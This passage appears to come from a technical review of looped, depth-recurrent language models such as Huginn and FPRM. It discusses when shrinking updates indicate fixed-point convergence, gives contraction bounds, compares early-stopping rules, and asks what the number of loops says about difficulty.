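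They would then measure the absolute and relative length of each layer's update and its cosine with the stream. They would do this separately at the answer position and at the names along the chain. They would also skip each update at one token at a time and patch the intermediate names, to find the last layer at which each still affects the answer.

If the layers that affect the answer come later as the distance grows but the lengths of the updates stay the same, update size does not reflect the extra steps. If both change together, and longer updates also have larger effects among questions with the same number of hops, update size could be a substitute for skipping and patching that takes less compute. If neither changes even though the answers are right, the model may have computed the results for all distances before it reached the question, or found a shortcut that the design did not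 exclude.

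## Looped models, where shrinking updates can show that computation has converged

CALM's saturation rule is unreliable because a small update at one layer can be followed by a large one at the next. A looped model repeats the same layers, so if one pass leaves the state exactly as it was (a fixed point), the next pass receives the same input and again changes nothing.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped language model, Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into vectors, e. A block of four layers, R, then starts from a random state s₀ and repeatedly computes

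sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

Two final layers turn the last state into probabilities. With 32 loops, the text passes through 132 layers in sequence. Because the block receives e on every pass, the final state can depend on the text rather than on the random start.

### What a small step guarantees

A step here is the change that one whole pass makes to the state. A small step guarantees that the state is near a fixed point if the block is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor. For a block F and a contraction factor q below 1,

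|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ q|x − y|

for all states x and y. A contraction has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting state. If the last step had length s, the next has length at most qs, the one after that at most q²s, and so on. The remaining distance to the fixed point is therefore at most

s(q + q² + q³ + …) = sq/(1 − q).

Suppose the last step had length 0.01. If q is 0.5, the fixed point is at most 0.01 away. If q is 0.95, it could be as much as 0.19 away, and the model might need 58 more loops to get within 0.01 of the fixed point.

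This guarantee does not hold for distinct layers, even if each one is a contraction. Suppose one layer computes x/2 and the next computes x/2 + 5. Both have q = 0.5, but the first has its fixed point at 0 and the second at 10. At x = 0, the first layer changes nothing and the second makes an update of 5.

Using the bound also requires knowing q, and the ratio between successive steps can underestimate it. Suppose the distance to the fixed point has two perpendicular parts, one that starts at 1 and halves on every loop, and one that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 5% on every loop. The fifth and sixth steps have lengths of about 0.032 and 0.016. Estimating q from their ratio gives 0.51 and a bound of 0.017 on the remaining distance, but the actual distance after the sixth step is 0.075, nearly all of it in the slow part.

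### Whether trained blocks are contractions

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues built FPRM, a small looped model for puzzles that stops looping when its updates become small. Between loops, the model multiplies the state by a learned factor α and adds the input again. If the layers enlarge the difference between any two states by a factor of at most λ, the loop is a contraction whenever αλ is below 1. Training doesn't enforce this condition, and on some inputs the state oscillated without settling. *Solve the Loop* (2026) gives a similar proof that the distance to the fixed point shrinks by a constant factor per loop, but notes that the proof's assumption may fail in a trained transformer.

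FPRM deals with oscillation by averaging the new state with the old one. If the block maps the state x to −1.1x, the state changes sign on every loop and moves further from the fixed point at 0. Averaging x and −1.1x gives −0.05x, so the state converges quickly. But giving the new state very little weight also makes the step short, even when the state is far from the fixed point. FPRM therefore measures the full change the block computes before averaging, called the residual.

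A small residual still doesn't always mean that the state has reached a fixed point. In *Reasoning on the Simplex*, Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues (2026) ran the public FPRM model on 1,000 sudoku puzzles. It solved 89% of them, but the median residual when it stopped was 3.1% of the state's length, and no residual was below 0.1%. They also ran the model for 8,000 steps on 128 puzzles. On 75% of these, they still found a direction in which the block enlarged small differences. So the answers can be right and stable while the state keeps changing.

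Many tokens' states in Huginn converged, but the state for "3" in a maths question went into an orbit, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. In an orbit, the step length can stay constant however long the loop runs. Geiping and colleagues found the same patterns from different random starts, so the text determines the pattern more than the initial noise does. The orbit and the drift show that Huginn's block isn't a contraction everywhere, though it may act like one near many of its fixed points.

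Individual layers can still make large updates after a loop has converged. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the state often follows a stable cycle from layer to layer and returns to the same point after each pass. For example, one layer could add (3, 0) and the next (−3, 0) on every pass. Only the change over a complete pass, which is zero in this example, shows that the loop has converged.

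Norm growth can also make a loop look converged when it isn't. Movahedi and colleagues found that the state can grow without limit in a pre-norm loop with no scaling. If each pass adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the relative step size is only 0.1 after 100 passes, but another 300 passes would turn the state by 60°. Huginn largely avoids this problem because it normalises the state at the end of every pass.

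### How soon tokens converge

Geiping and colleagues tested a stopping rule on Huginn without extra training. After each loop, the model computes its next-token distribution and stops when the KL divergence from the previous loop's distribution falls below 0.0005. They used the first 50 questions from several MMLU categories and let the model answer freely. It took about 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model scored 5.56 with the rule and 5.63 without it.

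Stopping early also causes fewer problems for later tokens than in CALM. If an earlier token stopped after five loops, a later token on its tenth loop attends to the earlier token's fifth state. Every loop uses the same matrices to compute keys and values, so those computed from the fifth state are in the form needed on the tenth loop.

Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured both step size and changes in predictions in a model with 57 million parameters. The model was trained on 12.9 billion tokens of web text, with a random number of loops that averaged about eight. The average step size fell as the model looped, and so did the average KL divergence between successive predictions, from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16.

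Logan counted a token as still changing if this divergence was above 0.001. The median token had converged by about loop 6. At loop 7, 33% of tokens were still changing, and the 10% still changing at loop 8 needed the full eight loops. By loop 16, only 0.1% were still changing. On average, spaces and line breaks converged earliest, and words that carry most of the meaning converged latest.

The validation loss fell from 3.80 with one loop to 3.20 with eight, then stayed at 3.20 up to 32 loops. Loops after the eighth barely changed the predictions or their quality. This result is much closer to the simple reading, that small updates mean little computation, than anything researchers have found in ordinary transformers.

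Between loops 8 and 16, the average KL divergence fell by about 40% per loop. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so the changes would shrink by about 23% per loop, which gives a rough estimate of 0.77 for q. If q were 0.77 for every token, the remaining distance would be at most 3.4 times the last step. But this estimate comes from an average, and some tokens must converge more slowly.

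The averages also don't show that step length predicts which tokens have settled. Both averages fall as the number of loops grows, which could happen even if the tokens with the smallest steps at a given loop don't have the most stable predictions. A better test would compare tokens at the same loop.

Logan then stopped each token once its KL divergence fell below a threshold. This matched the loss of running all eight loops while using an average of 4.94, or 38% fewer. A linear classifier trained to predict when the top token would stop changing needed an average of 7.99 loops for the same loss. Logan's test program was no faster with early stopping, because it still ran the later loops and discarded their results. Running five loops for every token was about 1.5 times as fast as running eight, which roughly indicates the largest speedup early stopping could give. The results come from one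 small model trained once.

### Step length and the change between steps

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, argue that step length can mislead when a state moves in a spiral. The steps may become short and stay at about the same length while their direction keeps changing. They instead measure the change between successive steps, which they call acceleration:

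aₖ = |Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁|,

where Δₖ is the step at loop k. Their rule stops when this is below a threshold twice in a row. They compared it with rules based on step length and KL divergence in a 12-layer model like GPT-2 that loops over three separate parts of the network.

Raising the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 reduced the time per token under the acceleration rule by 38%, from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, while perplexity stayed almost the same. The KL rule also preserved perplexity but was slower, because it calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary. With the step-length rule, perplexity got worse above a threshold of 0.001 and much worse at 0.01. The comparison didn't include accuracy on any task.

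Some of the acceleration rule's advantage over the step-length rule may come from using the same thresholds for different quantities. Pappone and colleagues report cosines of about 0.5 to 0.65 between successive steps late in training. If two steps have lengths 0.02 and 0.01 and a cosine of 0.5, the acceleration is 0.017. With a threshold of 0.015, the step-length rule would stop the loop at this point, but the acceleration rule, which also has to meet its threshold twice, would not. Comparing the rules at the same average number of loops would show whether acceleration is a better signal.

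Acceleration doesn't fall to zero on a steady spiral either. If two steps both have length 0.01 and the direction turns by 60° between them, the acceleration is also 0.01. Acceleration is zero when a state drifts in a straight line at constant speed, as Huginn's state for "wrong" roughly did, so the acceleration rule could stop the loop while the state is still moving.

### Adding an unchanged prediction

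In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), two models that stop when their steps become small reached their full accuracy on difficult mazes within 20 to 35 loops. But even the one that stopped sooner ran for about 108 loops on average. The answer had stopped changing long before the steps were small enough to end the run.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Recursive Reasoning in Looped Transformers*, decide when to stop by checking both the predicted answer and the size of the updates. They take the average squared length of the last two updates and divide it by the highest value so far. The model runs at least four loops and stops when, for two loops in a row, this ratio is at most 0.15 and the answer has stayed the same. Because the lengths are squared, an update can still be about 39% as long as at the peak, so this rule accepts much larger updates than FPRM's does if the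 answer is stable.

They tested it on 1,000 very hard sudoku puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right. All six versions of their method also lengthen or shorten each update according to how consistent recent updates have been. The table includes the most and least accurate versions. An update here means one use of a recurrent layer, and each loop contains 36 updates.

| Stopping rule | Puzzles solved | Mean updates | Median updates |
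|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 loops | 90.4% | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| FPRM, which stops when steps are small | 91.1% | 1,497 | 284 |
| Combined rule, most accurate version | 91.2% | 317 | 162 |
| Combined rule, least accurate version | 89.1% | 319 | 144 |

The most accurate version used 72.5% fewer updates than always running 32 loops. This saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, which is only eight puzzles and comes from the best of six versions. FPRM's average number of updates is high because of a few puzzles, one of which took 25,838 updates. Its median is less than twice that of the combined rule.

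About half the puzzles stopped after four loops, the earliest point the rule allows. This suggests that the four-loop minimum, and perhaps the requirement that the answer stay unchanged, accounts for much of the saving. Wang and colleagues don't report results with either condition on its own, so it isn't clear how much the size of the updates contributes.

A minimum number of loops can also prevent a serious error, stopping before the computation has converged. In a language model that Daulbaev and colleagues trained, the first steps after the model fixes a new token are short even when the state is still far from settled. A rule based only on step size would treat these short steps as convergence. The same model scored 32.0% on a set of science questions after one step, 28.4% after eight and 49.5% after 16, so most of the improvement came after a long period with none.

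Convergence also depends on the input staying the same. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (Geiping, Yang and Su, 2025) speeds up Huginn by starting on later tokens before earlier ones are final. If an earlier token changes, the later tokens have a new fixed point, and their small steps can become large again. The method therefore finalises a token only when the relative step size is below a threshold for that token and all unfinished tokens before it. Finalising a token too soon can slow the convergence of the next one and make errors accumulate.

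### Converging to a wrong answer

Convergence doesn't show that the answer is right. A block that returned the same blank grid for every sudoku would reach its fixed point after one loop and never solve a puzzle. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* varies how strongly a trained model adds the puzzle back in on each loop. At the trained strength of 0.47, the state reached a stable fixed point on 91% of puzzles. At 0.1 it didn't converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few loops to a single fixed point that no longer solved the puzzle.

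Wrong fixed points also occur without such interference. Daulbaev and colleagues built a model, GFPR, whose state is a probability distribution over the nine digits for each cell, plus some working space. The block provably has at least one fixed point, but that point may not be unique or correct, and the loop may not reach it. On a few puzzles, the model settled on a stable but wrong grid.

In this design, the size of a step limits how much the prediction can change. If a cell's probabilities are 60% for 7 and 30% for 3, and no probability changes by more than 10 percentage points in a step, 7 must stay ahead. The size of a step in an ordinary state vector provides no such guarantee.

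A small residual can still help identify right answers when the model tries the same puzzle several times. Daulbaev and colleagues cite results for EqR, another looped model, which solves 93.0% of hard sudoku puzzles in one attempt. Running it from 128 starting states and choosing the answer with the smallest residual raises this to 99.8%. If the residual were unrelated to correctness, this method would do no better than choosing at random. Comparing attempts at the same puzzle also avoids the main problem with earlier work on predicting correctness from hidden states.

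Sudoku may suit this method especially well. Each puzzle has one solution, and training encourages the model to settle on it, so wrong states may be less stable. A language model can settle just as firmly on a common misconception, and the contraction bound would not distinguish this from settling on a correct answer.

### What the number of loops measures

Harder inputs often take more loops. FPRM used more loops on sudoku puzzles with more empty cells and on longer sequences of shuffles, a task like the one Merrill and Sabharwal studied. But the number of loops also depends partly on how efficient the model's learned method is, and the model may not have learned the fastest one. Movahedi and colleagues note that the number of loops FPRM uses grows faster than the logarithm of the sequence's length, although logarithmic growth would be enough for one of the shuffling tasks.

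The number of loops a token needs also depends on training. Logan's main model, trained with about eight loops on average, stopped improving at eight, and a smaller one trained with about four stopped improving at four. The two models also differed in size and training text, but the pattern suggests that a model learns to finish within the number of loops it usually gets in training. The same token might therefore take six loops in one model and three in another.

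The MMLU result is weak evidence about difficulty for a different reason. Huginn scored only 31% on MMLU overall, where guessing gives 25%, so many of its extra steps on moral scenarios probably didn't lead to right answers. The averages also depend on the mix of tokens in each reply, as with HyperLens.

Accuracy at different numbers of loops gives better evidence. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K maths problems with one loop and about 35% with 32. On HellaSwag, it came close to its best score after eight loops. On the harder ARC science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same each time, so the extra loops seem to reflect how much information the model had to use rather than how hard the questions were.

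Measurements taken after convergence can't show what happened in the earlier loops. At a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing, whether the model reached that point by a general method or by a shortcut. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers that all scored 100% on problems like those in training. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and for one training recipe it ranged from 10% to 95% depending only on the random seed. The models had converged well before their last loop, so skipping late loops could not have shown which ones had learned a general method.
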